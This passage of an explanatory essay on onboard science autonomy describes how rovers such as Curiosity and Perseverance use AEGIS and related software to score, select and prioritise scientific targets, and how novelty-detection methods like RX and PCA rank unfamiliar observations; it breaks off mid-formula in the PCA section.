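# How autonomous explorers are told what is scientifically interesting

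## What an autonomous explorer must decide without its scientists

Onboard science autonomy is software on a spacecraft, rover or underwater vehicle that selects, measures, ranks or discards scientific data without waiting for people. In *Automating Science on Mars*, Francis and Estlin (2018) describe its scope as choosing which measurements to make and which to send to Earth, and they distinguish it from autonomous navigation. Science autonomy needs a measure of whether a boulder deserves a closer look, while navigation software only has to steer the rover around it. Somebody has to supply that measure in a form that a computer can calculate. Geologists in the field seldom have to define such a measure, because they can look at an outcrop and walk over to the part that catches their eye.

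### Delay, relay and downlink

Mars is on average more than 140 million miles from Earth (L3Harris, *Millions of Miles from Home*, 2026), so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to cross, and a question and its answer take twice that. Contact is less frequent than this delay alone would allow, because a lander loses sight of Earth for about 12 hours a day as the planet turns, and a fast direct link would need a large radio that uses a lot of power (Gladden and Waggoner, *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars*, 2025). Rovers therefore send their data to orbiters passing overhead, which have more power and a nearly constant view of Earth. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) says 99.9% of Perseverance's science data travels this way.

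Downlink, meaning both the transmission of data to Earth and the limited capacity for it, depends on when an orbiter is in view and how much data it can take. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) gives a top rate of 2 megabits per second from rover to orbiter. At that rate, ten minutes of contact would carry about 150 megabytes. The orbiters also have their own science to do. Gladden and Waggoner note that neither NASA nor the European Space Agency (ESA) has ever devoted a Mars orbiter to relay alone, and they describe the network's parts as ageing and brittle. Bartels reported in June that one of those parts, the MAVEN orbiter, is permanently lost (*Mars orbiter MAVEN is lost, NASA confirms*, 2026).

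A radio fault in late 2026 showed how much Perseverance's science depends on its communications link. On 30 October the rover's main relay radio stopped sending its regular signal to the onboard computer, and engineers then found that the backup was transmitting at about half its normal power. They stopped using both radios and switched to the slow direct link to Earth. According to Jspace News, they also stopped the instruments and cameras to keep that link free for diagnostic data. New science images had begun to arrive again by 7 December, when David (2026) asked in *Perseverance Mars Rover* whether the radio was fixed but had no confirmed answer.

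The farther a spacecraft is from Earth, the harder it is to direct. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) list long delays, narrow bandwidth and intermittent contact among the reasons people on Earth cannot direct a highly adaptable spacecraft step by step. Underwater vehicles on Earth have a similar difficulty because seawater absorbs radio waves.

### A rover's day

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) studied 67 sols of work by the Curiosity rover and its ground team, the scientists and engineers on Earth who plan the rover's activities and read its data. The team plans at three levels. Strategic plans cover weeks or months. "Supratactical" plans cover about a week and outline each sol's main objectives and its limits on energy, time and data. In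 tactical planning, the team checks how the last plan went and turns the outline into commands for one sol, or for several at weekends.

The rover receives its commands in the morning. It then has three to five sessions with relay orbiters, but only some of them deliver data before the next planning shift starts. The last session to deliver data in time is called the decisional pass. The team has to schedule the observations it needs ahead of that pass and keep the data volume within the predicted capacity. It also has to avoid driving the rover away afterwards, since pictures of a place don't help much in choosing targets once the rover has left.

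Suppose a rover receives commands at ten in the morning on a sol when it will drive (the hours here are illustrative). It measures rocks that the team chose from the previous day's pictures, then drives from noon until two. It photographs its new surroundings, and an orbiter collects the pictures at four. The team plans during the Martian night, and new commands arrive at ten the next morning. By then the rover has spent twenty hours at its new location, several of them in daylight, without instructions from Earth about which rocks to measure there.

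Sometimes the rover must wait an extra sol, or Martian day, for its next plan. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's afternoon falls later each day in California, returning to the same time after about five weeks. According to Spaceflight101's *MSL Science Planning & Operations*, the Curiosity team planned to live on Martian time for 90 sols, then let the start of its shift move from 6 a.m. to no later than 1 p.m. When data arrive too late for a shift starting by then, the team misses the next uplink. Gaines and colleagues call the sols in between "restricted" because the team allows little activity that would make the data outdated before it can use them to plan.

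Some of a rover's work needs no target, and Francis and Estlin mention wide panoramas, pictures of the sky and analyses in the onboard laboratory. Curiosity's ChemCam does need one, because it fires a laser at rocks up to 7 metres away and reads their chemistry from a spot usually less than a millimetre across. The rover often has spare capacity for such work. Gaines and colleagues found unused vehicle resources in the campaigns they studied, and one suggestion from their interviews with operations staff was to let the rover use leftover resources for activities it added itself.

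### Three decisions that need a measure of value

When scientists can't direct an explorer, its software may have to decide what to measure next, what to transmit, or where to go. These decisions use different resources, and mistakes in them have different consequences.

*What to measure next* is a choice among the rocks, patches or events that the software has identified as candidate targets. Each measurement takes time and energy, and once the rover drives on, it may never be able to reach a target it skipped. The software may also choose how long to measure. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance, scans a rock point by point. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Science in Space* that when a reading satisfies a rule written on Earth, PIXL typically extends it from 10 seconds to 40, which doubles the expected signal-to-noise ratio. The extra time is limited, though, and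 early points can use it up before the scan reaches more interesting ones.

An autonomous explorer must decide what to transmit because its downlink is limited. In the early 1990s, NASA planners worked on MESUR, a concept for sixteen landers spread over Mars, each with a seismometer. *Distributed Instruments for Planetary Surface Science* (Rossi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that each lander would have produced about 100 megabits a day, and that the planners thought they could cut this to 10 by compressing the data and using software to detect seismic events, but only once they understood the planet's seismic background well enough. A detector configured before then might discard a kind of tremor that no one had thought to define, and scientists on Earth couldn't discover the mistake because they would never receive the data. Designers of instruments for icy moons, such as JPL's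 prototype Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, have to plan for much larger cuts.

*Where to go* determines which rocks an explorer can reach. Endurance, a proposed lunar rover, would drive about 2,000 kilometres across the Moon's far side and gather samples at 12 sites. *Final Report of the Endurance Science Workshop 2023* (Keane, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of the mission. In the first, planners could choose sites purely by scientific priority, but a robotic craft could return only 2.4 kilograms of samples. In the second, the rover had to end its route at the lunar south pole, where astronauts could collect 100 kilograms. The US survey of priorities in planetary science recommended the second version for its lower cost and higher scientific return. Even good scores for each stop would not have settled this choice, which also depended on cost and how much material could be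 returned.

Even a fixed schedule or a random draw contains a judgement about value. A rover that takes a picture every ten metres prioritises even coverage of distance. One that sends its data in the order of collection prioritises the morning's data over the afternoon's whenever the link can't carry everything. The odds in a random draw depend on what is being drawn. If software aims a laser at a random pixel of an image, its chance of hitting a given rock is proportional to the rock's area in the image, so large and nearby rocks are more likely to be hit. If it outlines the rocks first and then picks one at random, a pebble has the same chance as a boulder.

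Results from AEGIS, the targeting software on Curiosity, show how far rules for choosing targets can diverge. AEGIS ranks rocks by preferences that scientists set beforehand. Wang and colleagues report that, over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, it selected the preferred material more than 93% of the time, against about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. They add that this measures how often AEGIS found the requested material, not whether it discovered anything new. The result is also a success only for someone who wants that material, since a geologist trying to estimate what the ground is mostly made of would do better with untargeted measurements.

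### Four rocks

Suppose a rover has stopped in front of four rocks and can measure only one before dark. Its software finds their outlines in a picture and describes each rock by a feature vector, a list of numbers such as size, brightness and shape. In this example, the list has only two numbers. The software has no access to the last column, which lists what a geologist would notice in the same picture.

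| Rock | Width (cm) | Brightness (0 to 1) | What a geologist would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.40 | Plain grey block, like most on the route |
| B | 28 | 0.41 | Grey block with fine layers |
| C | 9 | 0.85 | Pale rock with a mineral vein |
| D | 14 | 0.08 | Very dark, smooth rock |

To choose, the software needs a proxy objective, a computable quantity that stands in for the value people care about. One candidate is a weighted sum of width and brightness, with width divided by 30 so that both run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, rock A scores highest, at 1.40 against 1.34 for B, 1.15 for C and 0.55 for D. Doubling the weight on brightness puts C first, at 2.00 against 1.80 for A.

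Engineers can test such a rule against reference labels, which are human judgements of which targets are interesting. Suppose several geologists look at the picture and most choose B for its layers. The rule then fails with both sets of weights, and no other weights would put B first, because its two numbers lie between those of the other three rocks. To fix this, someone has to think of a feature that registers layering. The labels are also limited, because they record what people thought of a picture before any instrument had touched the rock.

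The example also helps to distinguish four words that are easily confused. B is *interesting* in the ordinary sense that a scientist who sees it wants to know more. Engineers collect labels because no agreed formula captures that reaction.

D is *novel* if the rover has recorded nothing so dark before. Software can compute novelty by comparing an observation with the record of earlier ones, without any information about geology. The same computation would also give a high score to a deep shadow or a scrap of the rover's own landing gear.

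A measurement is *informative* if it can be expected to reduce uncertainty about a stated question, so the ranking of targets changes with the question. If the team wants to know which of two chemically different cliffs shed the grey blocks, A, the dullest rock in the picture, may be the best one to measure, and D may be irrelevant.

Whether a target is *useful to the mission* also depends on objectives, costs and timing. C is the useful choice if the team is charting mineral veins that week. An ordinary rock can be useful too. Francis and Estlin describe stops with three kinds of rock in reach, where AEGIS had already measured one and the team could spend its short time on the other two. NASA mission teams write down much of what they consider useful before launch in a science traceability matrix, a table that links goals to measurements and measurements to instruments. What scientists find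 interesting can change after the table is written. When the Cassini spacecraft discovered a plume rising from Saturn's moon Enceladus, probably fed by a habitable ocean, it carried instruments suited only to low-mass compounds. Ono and colleagues explain that when the mission's science was defined, no evidence supported the idea that Enceladus might harbour life.

### From field tests to flight

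Work on these choices began with rovers on Earth. Around 2000, the Nomad rover searched for meteorites in Antarctica, combining camera and spectrometer readings to estimate each rock's type, and identified a meteorite in the field. In the following years, JPL tested OASIS, a system that picked out rocks of interest in images while a planner checked whether the rover had the resources for another observation. In the mid-2000s, JPL also linked Earth satellites so that signs of a volcanic eruption in coarse images triggered a request for a detailed image from Earth Observing One. Rossi and colleagues write that the satellite took the picture only if it fitted the schedule without displacing something of higher priority.

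AEGIS grew out of the same early JPL research. Engineers uploaded it to the Opportunity rover in 2009 and installed it on Curiosity in October 2015. After months of trials in which they gradually gave it more authority, they released it for routine use in May 2016. By March 2018 it had aimed Curiosity's ChemCam instrument at more than 130 targets that ChemCam would otherwise not have measured. In 2022, AEGIS began choosing targets for the SuperCam laser on Perseverance, and the rover's PIXL instrument began deciding when to take longer measurements. ESA's planned Rosalind Franklin rover will start more cautiously. NASA intends to run the learning software for the rover's mass spectrometer, one of its main instruments, on Earth at first, where it will advise scientists.

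Field trials have given rovers more scientific autonomy than any flight mission has. In a 2025 study with the Zoë rover, scientists encoded competing geological explanations, and the rover's software updated a map of them as readings came in and used the map to guide exploration. The rover collected more data per command cycle with this method, though Wang and colleagues point out that people took some of the readings with hand-held instruments. On Mars, AEGIS and PIXL still work from preferences and thresholds that people on Earth set in advance.

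## Features and priorities that scientists set in advance

Before a rover can rank rocks that nobody on Earth has seen, scientists must decide which properties it should calculate and how much each one counts. AEGIS, which JPL has run on Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance, receives those decisions as a target signature, a list of the feature values the scientists want and the weight of each. The ground team sends a signature with the day's commands and can change it for every run.

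JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* describes one such run, on 14 July 2016. Curiosity finished a 13-metre drive and photographed the ground with its navigation camera a few minutes later. The team had set the AEGIS software to find bright outcrop (bedrock exposed at the surface) because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose. AEGIS chose a rock that met the criteria, and ChemCam had fired its laser at a grid of nine points on it less than half an hour after the picture was taken.

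### Finding objects in a grey picture

Curiosity's navigation picture is a grid of grey values, so AEGIS first has to find objects in it, using an algorithm called Rockster (short for "rock segmentation through edge regrouping"). Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues describe the steps in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*. Rockster measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and links the sharpest changes into lines. Some of these lines trace the horizon or markings inside a rock, so it cuts them all into gently curving pieces and joins pieces whose ends lie close together. It then fills the background, as a paint program would, to separate the closed shapes from the ground around them. Each closed shape becomes a candidate target.

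On Mars a closed shape is usually a rock, but it can also be a small crater or a patch of shaded sand. Emspak (2017) mentions in *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* that AEGIS sometimes included a rock's shadow in the rock's outline. Outcrop is harder to outline than a loose stone because thin soil covers parts of its edge, although the joining step closes many of the gaps.

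Engineers can set Rockster to find more rocks and accept more false detections, or the reverse. They usually chose fewer false detections, because an instrument with a narrow field of view wastes a measurement if it is aimed at a shadow. With that setting, the software misses more of the rocks in the picture. A rock without a closed outline never gets a score, even if it would have matched the signature well.

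### Turning a rock into numbers

AEGIS then computes a feature vector for each outline. One feature, *brightness*, is the average grey value of the pixels inside the outline. Shadows and the angle of the sun affect it, so it only roughly indicates how reflective the rock is. It still helps separate flat outcrop, which generally looks brighter, from shaded rocks that stick up out of the soil.

*Size* can be the number of pixels, the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the outline, or the length of the ellipse that fits it best. Opportunity's version had no distance measurements, so a 10-centimetre stone 2 metres away counted as the same size as a 30-centimetre stone 6 metres away. *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, by Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, describes the version for Curiosity, which also estimates true size from a stereo pair of pictures.

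The same ellipse also gives a measure of shape. If *a* is half its length and *b* half its width, its eccentricity is √(1 − *b*²/*a*²), which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse narrows. An outline four-fifths as wide as it is long already has an eccentricity of 0.6. AEGIS also computes a "ruggedness" score, the square of the perimeter divided by the area. A circle scores about 12.6 and a square 16, but a smooth rectangle four times as long as it is wide scores 25. A long, smooth rock can therefore score as high as a compact, jagged one.

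Geologists care about a rock's shape because it gives clues to the rock's history. A well-rounded rock may have travelled far in running water, while an angular one probably broke off nearby. *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission* (Castaño, Anderson and colleagues, 2003), a paper from the JPL research that led to AEGIS, describes a more direct measure of angularity. The measure estimates how sharply the rock's outline bends at each point and takes the standard deviation of those values, so a perfectly round outline scores zero.

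Their research system also measured *texture*, using 12 Gabor filters. Each filter responds most strongly where light and dark alternate at a particular spacing and in a particular direction. Three spacings and four directions gave 12 numbers per pixel. The flight software uses a much cruder measure, the variance of the grey values inside the outline (Opportunity's version added two similar statistics). Variance doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of a finely layered rock would destroy the layers but leave the variance unchanged.

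For this reason, AEGIS would have as much trouble with the layered block in the earlier four-rock example as the simple weighted sum did. Estlin and colleagues list texture, layering and colour among features that researchers had explored but not yet flown. An outline's feature vector also omits what the rock is made of and whether it lies above or below its neighbours in the sequence of beds. Scientists may care about all of these properties, but they can't assign weights to them because the software doesn't compute them.

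### Filters, scores and distances

Before ranking the candidate targets, AEGIS discards some of them. The team can exclude rocks that are too small or too far away for the laser, and the software removes anything that overlaps the rover's body or lies too close to the sun in the sky. If no targets remain, the rover makes no measurement.

On Opportunity, each surviving target got a score *f* = α₁*x*₁ + βα₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two feature values. Each α is 1 if the scientists want high values of that feature and −1 if they want low ones, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the second feature. Earlier versions allowed any number of features, but Opportunity's was limited to two because AEGIS reused a command format from dust devil detection software that had room for only a few parameters. Curiosity's version removed that limit but kept the weighted sum.

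Castaño and colleagues had used a different formula in 2003. Scientists gave a wanted value *t* and a weight *w* for each feature, and the software ranked rocks by their weighted distance from the wanted values:

*d* = √( Σ *w*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *t*ₖ)² )

The rover selects the rock whose features are closest to the values the scientists set. Suppose they want a pale, nearly round rock, with a brightness of 0.8 and an eccentricity of 0.2, and the rover finds two candidates.

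| | Brightness | Eccentricity | Distance with weights 3 and 1 | Distance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 0.80 | 0.20 | | |
| Rock A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Rock B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Rock B ranks higher when brightness and eccentricity have equal weight, but rock A ranks higher when brightness has three times as much weight, since √(3 × 0.05² + 0.4²) is 0.41. The ranking flips when brightness has about 1.8 times the weight of eccentricity. Scientists therefore need to specify how much more brightness matters than eccentricity to determine which rock the rover measures.

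The two formulas can also rank the same rocks differently. In a weighted sum that favours brightness, a brighter rock always scores higher, all else being equal, so a rock with a brightness of 1.0 would rank ahead of one at 0.8. The distance formula would reverse that order if the scientists had asked for 0.8. On Curiosity, the team can approximate a preference for a middle value by filtering out everything too far above or below it. Francis and Estlin describe Curiosity's ranking as similarity to an optimum set of parameters, which sounds like a distance, but the formula published before the software went to Mars is a sum.

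Ranking rocks by their distance from the requested values could put the layered block from the four-rock example first, if the scientists happened to ask for a width of 28 centimetres and a brightness of 0.41. That would be luck, since the plain block beside it, at 30 centimetres and 0.40, would come a close second, and a plain block might rank first on the next stretch of ground.

After ranking, AEGIS aims at the middle of the target. JPL puts the pointing uncertainty of Curiosity's mast at about 2 milliradians, or a centimetre at 5 metres. This is accurate enough to hit a boulder but not a mineral vein less than 5 millimetres wide. AEGIS therefore has a second mode, in which scientists choose the target and the software only corrects the aim. It takes a close-up, finds the bright vein and adjusts the pointing, which adds about a minute and a half.

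### How often the rovers found what scientists asked for

In Opportunity's first sixteen runs, the ground team asked only for large rocks, dark rocks, light rocks or some combination of size and brightness. The results that Estlin and colleagues list add up to 117 detections, of which 97 were rock. Of the 20 mistakes, 19 came from three runs in scenes with no significant rocks.

AEGIS can select poor targets when nothing in view suits the signature it is given. On one sol a drive ended early, leaving the rover's wheel tracks in view, and AEGIS returned ten targets in the tracks. The team counted this as a false result but noted that it was arguably useful, since the mission had made discoveries in soil that the wheels had churned up. On another sol the top target was a group of cable pulls on the rover that stuck out beyond the area the software masks. Ranking always produces a top target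 unless a filter removes every candidate, and the team changed the settings after these runs. On two other stretches of bare soil, AEGIS correctly returned nothing.

The software had a larger test on Curiosity, where the team ran it 54 times between May 2016 and April 2017, its first year of routine use (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017, *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*). According to Emspak, the scientists wanted to measure bedrock of the Murray formation, a banded mudstone that may have settled in ancient lakes. They needed many measurements of the same kind of rock to find out whether its chemistry changed along the rover's route.

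The two rates that Wang and colleagues give, more than 93% and about 24%, come from this study. The lower one is the rate expected from "blind targeting", which Curiosity's team used before AEGIS. Francis, Estlin and colleagues explain in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that the laser measured whatever lay at a fixed position relative to the rover. Francis says in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) that it hit soil half the time.

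AEGIS kept its advantage over roughly the first four years, when JPL reports that it selected the preferred material more than 86% of the time, compared with less than 20% for blind pointing. Both rates are lower than in the first year, possibly because the preferred rock became scarcer along the route. If any rock or outcrop counts as a success, the rates are above 90% for AEGIS and below 40% for blind pointing, so a good part of the gain comes from telling rock from soil. ChemCam's average also rose from 255 laser shots a sol to 311, which JPL calls a 25% increase, though these averages give 22%.

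These strong results depend on brightness being a good indicator of bedrock, which can change with the terrain as the rover drives. Perseverance's default settings favour light-toned outcrop for the same reason, since bedrock there is usually paler than the soil around it. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that when there is no outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock. If the loose rocks are also few, small, dark or in shadow, it may pick a patch of pale soil between them, especially where the soil looks rough enough for Rockster to find closed outlines in it. Such cases are a small minority, and the team sometimes wants soil measurements anyway.

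When a rover travels quickly, AEGIS chooses many of the targets it measures. Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel in 83 sols, and the team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans. SuperCam measured 112 targets with its laser on the way. People chose 56 of them and AEGIS chose the other 56, including every target in 12 of the plans. As of 11 May 2026, JPL counted 596 AEGIS targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

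The team has also used AEGIS at times other than the end of a drive. On 30 March 2026, Curiosity's data arrived too late for a planning shift, and the scientists didn't know exactly where the rover was. Schwenzer (2026), who led the geology team that day, writes in *Mars Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852-4858* that the team planned two AEGIS observations instead of the usual one. The signature let them request a kind of rock without knowing whether one was in front of the rover.

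Some of the targets turned out to matter because of properties that weren't in any signature. On sol 1612, AEGIS picked the rock with the highest concentration of chlorine that ChemCam had ever measured. Fifty sols later it picked one with unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron, and both led the team to plan follow-up work. A target that AEGIS chose for Perseverance on sol 910 gave the first detection at Jezero crater of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system. AEGIS could not have recognised any of this from the brightness and shapes in a navigation picture. It found these targets by aiming the laser at more rock than the team could have reached otherwise.

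Ordinary results can be useful in the same way. At one stop, measurements from AEGIS targets showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry Perseverance's scientists were looking for, so the team drove on without spending time on a sample.

### Triggers for events

Unlike a rock, a dust devil may be gone in ten minutes. For passing events like this, scientists usually write their priority as a condition, telling the explorer to keep the picture or take another if the data cross some threshold.

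The detector for dust devils on the Spirit and Opportunity rovers compared successive pictures of the same view and marked the areas that had changed. Estlin and colleagues say the main difficulty was telling faint changes from noise in the images. The detector selected only sequences with movement for the rover to send, and it didn't point any instrument. To find clouds, the software looked for variation in the brightness of the sky. Both checks are easy to compute because the background is so plain.

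Earth Observing One, the satellite that JPL had linked to other spacecraft to catch eruptions, could also react to its own images. Its software counted unusually hot pixels to recognise volcanic activity and compared scenes to detect floods or melting ice, then requested another observation on a later pass. A later classifier searched for faint traces of sulphur on glaciers, a stand-in for possible signs of life on Jupiter's moon Europa. *Artificial Intelligence in Space and the Hunt for Life Beyond Earth* (Chien, 2023) outlines how a scheduler makes room for such a request by inserting a candidate observation, checking the timeline for conflicts and removing observations until no conflicts remain.

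PIXL's adaptive sampling on Perseverance also depends on a threshold. AEGIS uses a rock's appearance as a proxy for interesting chemistry, whereas PIXL measures the chemistry first and uses the result to determine whether to measure for longer. PIXL's proxy is therefore much closer to what the scientists care about, but it applies only after someone has placed the instrument against a rock.

In 2025, JPL tested dynamic targeting, a faster kind of trigger, on a small Earth satellite named CogniSAT-6. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead, and its software searched the picture for clouds. The software then had about a minute to decide whether to take a detailed image as the satellite passed overhead. In this test, it was set to capture clear views and avoid clouds, but a team studying storms could use the same detector with the preference reversed.

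### Examples, contacts and layers

Weights and thresholds require scientists to put numbers on things they normally judge by eye. The interface from Castaño and colleagues let scientists either type in the values they wanted or click on a rock in an earlier picture, and the software would rank other rocks by their resemblance to it. Castaño and colleagues demonstrated the system on 178 rocks from 25 pictures that a test rover had taken near Flagstaff, Arizona.

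Clicking on an example rock removes the need to guess whether "pale" means 0.7 or 0.9. The scientist still has to say which properties matter, because one example doesn't show whether they chose the rock for its colour, its roundness or the crack across its top.

Software can learn from many examples which image patterns matter. To train TextureCam, another JPL program, people label the pixels of training images by type of surface. The program then builds a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each apply a chain of simple tests to the brightness of neighbouring pixels. For a new picture, it gives the probability that each pixel belongs to each type. Estlin and colleagues say the trained model takes up only a few tens of kilobytes, and they planned to send it to Curiosity with AEGIS if memory allowed. Later accounts of AEGIS on Curiosity and Perseverance name only Rockster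 as its target finder.

With labels, scientists no longer have to define bedrock by its brightness, but they need pictures of it, so TextureCam can't learn to find something that the mission has never photographed. Doran, Rebbapragada and colleagues ran into this problem in *Scientist-Guided Autonomy for Self-Reliant Rovers* with contacts, the boundaries where two rock units meet. A contact can show what happened between the formation of one unit and the next, but a rover may have photographed both units many times before it reaches the contact.

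FORC (Finding Oriented Regions of Contact) detects an unfamiliar boundary between two geological units by combining maps of the familiar units on either side. TextureCam first produces a probability map for each unit. If the scientists know from orbital pictures that unit B lies above unit A, FORC shifts the map of A upwards and the map of B downwards by a set number of pixels, then multiplies them. Each pixel's contact score is the probability of A just below it times the probability of B just above. The score might be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at a real boundary, but 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 deep inside unit A, where the ground above is also A.

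Doran and colleagues tried FORC on a picture from Marias Pass, where Curiosity had found the pale Murray unit below the darker Stimson. Pixels scoring above 0.5 covered much of the visible contact, along with a few small false regions. The test used only one picture, of a place scientists already understood, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

The same team wrote FOLD (Fast Oriented-Layer Detector) to provide the missing numerical measure of layering. Layers produce many edges that run in the same direction, while an unlayered surface has edges running in all directions. FOLD measures the direction and strength of the brightness change at every pixel and sorts the directions into 256 bins, giving strong edges more weight. It then fits the result with a mixture of a bell curve around one preferred direction and a flat background. The score is α/(1 − α), where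 α is the bell curve's share of the mixture. One layered rock in their paper scored 4.8, meaning that about 83% of the weighted edges fitted a common direction.

They tested this score on 50 close-up images from ChemCam's camera, 25 with visible layers and 25 without. The area under the curve was 0.922, meaning that a randomly chosen layered image would score higher than a randomly chosen unlayered one about 92% of the time. This is good for a formula with no training data, but the sample is small, and on a route where layers are rarer than in the sample, false alarms would make up a larger share of the rover's reports. FOLD also estimates which way the layers run, so a laser can step across them and record how conditions changed from one bed to the next.

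*Expert Guided Rule Based Prioritization of Scientifically Relevant Images* describes a method for orbiters that builds a rule for each type of landform from attributes chosen by experts. The method gives a new image higher priority the more the image departs from the rule for its type, then uses the high-priority images to update the rules. Experts found the resulting order acceptable for pictures from a Mars orbiter, though this is a weaker standard than agreement with an order they had drawn up independently.

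Priorities can also allow for uncertainty. In *An Approach to Model Interest for Planetary Rover through DSmT*, Ceriotti, Vasile and colleagues (2012) gave each kind of sensor data its own look-up table. The tables for steepness, temperature and surface texture divide each point's rating among "interesting", "not interesting" and both at once, and when the data are poor, part of the rating moves to "unknown". If a point's steepness makes it 80% interesting and its temperature makes it 80% not interesting, the values in their tables put 92% of the combined rating in "both at once". This marks the evidence as conflicting instead of averaging the two ratings. The team demonstrated the method only in a synthetic landscape, using tables whose numbers people had invented.

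### What scientists can say about ground they have not seen

All these methods assume that scientists can state their priorities, given a suitable form to fill in. Smith, Niekum and colleagues tested that assumption in *Concepts for Science Autonomy during Robotic Traverse and Survey* (2005), using the Zoë rover in Chile's Atacama Desert, where a science team was looking for the limits of life.

They designed a small language for stating priorities. A scientist defines a class of rock by ranges of its features, says how common it must be in a patch of ground about 5 metres across, and attaches a reward for sampling such a patch. To prevent repetition, the scientist also sets a maximum share of samples for each class and a minimum distance between samples of the same class. The team discussed what it wanted and produced four signatures.

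| Rocks wanted | How common in the patch | Reward | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than 50 cm | More than 1 rock | 6 | *q* |
| 15 to 50 cm | More than 1 rock | 2 | *q* |
| High angularity | More than 50% | 8 | *q* |
| Albedo (reflectivity) above 0.9 | More than 5% | 10 | 2*q* |

The scientists said that the language made sense, and they assigned rewards with no recorded difficulty. They refused to put a number on the share of samples, saying only that they wanted equal amounts of three classes and twice as much of the fourth, so the table contains an undefined *q*. Angularity has no number either, because the researchers hadn't told the scientists how it would be measured.

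The most valuable class, pale quartz rocks, caused the most trouble. The team wanted these rocks because photosynthetic microbes sometimes live inside them, and set the threshold at an albedo of 0.9. As far as Smith and colleagues could tell, no rock in the area was that bright. The team had pictures of suitable rocks from earlier sites and could have measured them, but didn't. A rover using this threshold would have skipped every quartz rock in the area, so it would not have sent back the borderline examples that might have alerted the team to the mistake.

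Smith and colleagues also tried to test the priorities in practice. A human operator stood in for the software, driving the rover by its cameras and choosing where to sample. The trial settled little because it had only three runs of two to four samples each, and the preview pictures were so coarse that the operator moved around more or less at random. Stopping to look also cut the rover's average speed by more than half compared with sampling at regular intervals, a loss that could outweigh any gain from choosing better targets.

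Their firmest conclusion was that numerical thresholds were a major source of problems, and they recommended using examples from the site instead, such as "rocks like these three that we observed yesterday". Numerical ranges suit a team that arrives with a hypothesis, as the team looking for quartz did, but they work much less well for discoveries. Smith and colleagues mention the "blueberries", small mineral balls that the Mars Exploration Rovers found and that scientists took as evidence of past water. Nobody had predicted them, so no one could have written a signature for them before the first pictures arrived.

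## Scoring observations by how unlike earlier ones they are

A novelty score measures how much a new observation differs from earlier ones, so scientists can use it without knowing what they are looking for. Nobody could have described the blueberries to a rover beforehand, but software might have picked them out by comparing them with everything the rover had already photographed. Scientists still have to choose which features the software compares and which earlier observations it compares against, and these choices can change the ranking as much as the choice of formula does.

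### Distance from the familiar

Castaño and colleagues gave their 2003 system three novelty scores alongside its target signatures. The first uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts the rocks seen so far into *k* groups. It starts from provisional group centres, assigns each rock to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rocks, and repeats the last two steps. The score of a new rock with feature vector *x* is its distance from the nearest centre *c*ⱼ:

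*s*(*x*) = minⱼ ‖*x* − *c*ⱼ‖

A rock's area can be thousands of pixels, while its eccentricity never exceeds 1, so area would dominate this distance. The team therefore rescaled each feature using its average and spread across the sample.

Rescaling treats the features one at a time, but a combination of two values can be strange when neither value is. The RX detector, which Irving Reed and Xiaoli Yu published in 1990, takes combinations into account:

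*s*(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average of a set of background observations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which gives how widely each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The score is the square of the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose a camera measures red and infrared brightness, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Surfaces that are bright in one tend to be bright in the other, with a correlation of 0.8. A pixel at (1.5, 1.5) and a pixel at (1.5, −1.5) are the same ordinary distance from the average. RX gives the first a score of 2.5 and the second 22.5, because few surfaces are bright in red and dark in infrared.

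RX has a weakness when the record contains two very different kinds of rock. Their average lies in the empty space between them, so a rock unlike either kind could get a low score. The second score in the 2003 system avoids this by fitting several bell-shaped distributions to the record and adding them up:

*p*(*x*) = Σⱼ *P*(*j*) *p*(*x* | *j*)

*P*(*j*) is the share of rocks that belong to distribution *j*, and *p*(*x* | *j*) is the probability density of *x* under that distribution. A rock's novelty is inversely proportional to *p*(*x*), the overall density across all the distributions, so a rock in the gap between distributions scores high.

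For the third score, the software learns a boundary that encloses all the earlier rocks in feature space and ranks a new rock by how far it falls outside that boundary. In a field test, this method gave a fairly high rank to a picture of petrified wood that geologists working remotely had not identified.

### Errors of reconstruction

Another way to detect novelty is to compress an observation using patterns from earlier ones, rebuild it, and measure what went missing. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in feature space along which the earlier observations vary most. The software keeps the first *k* directions as the columns of a matrix *U* and rebuilds each new observation from those alone:

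*x̂* = *UU*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*) + *μ*, with the score *s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖

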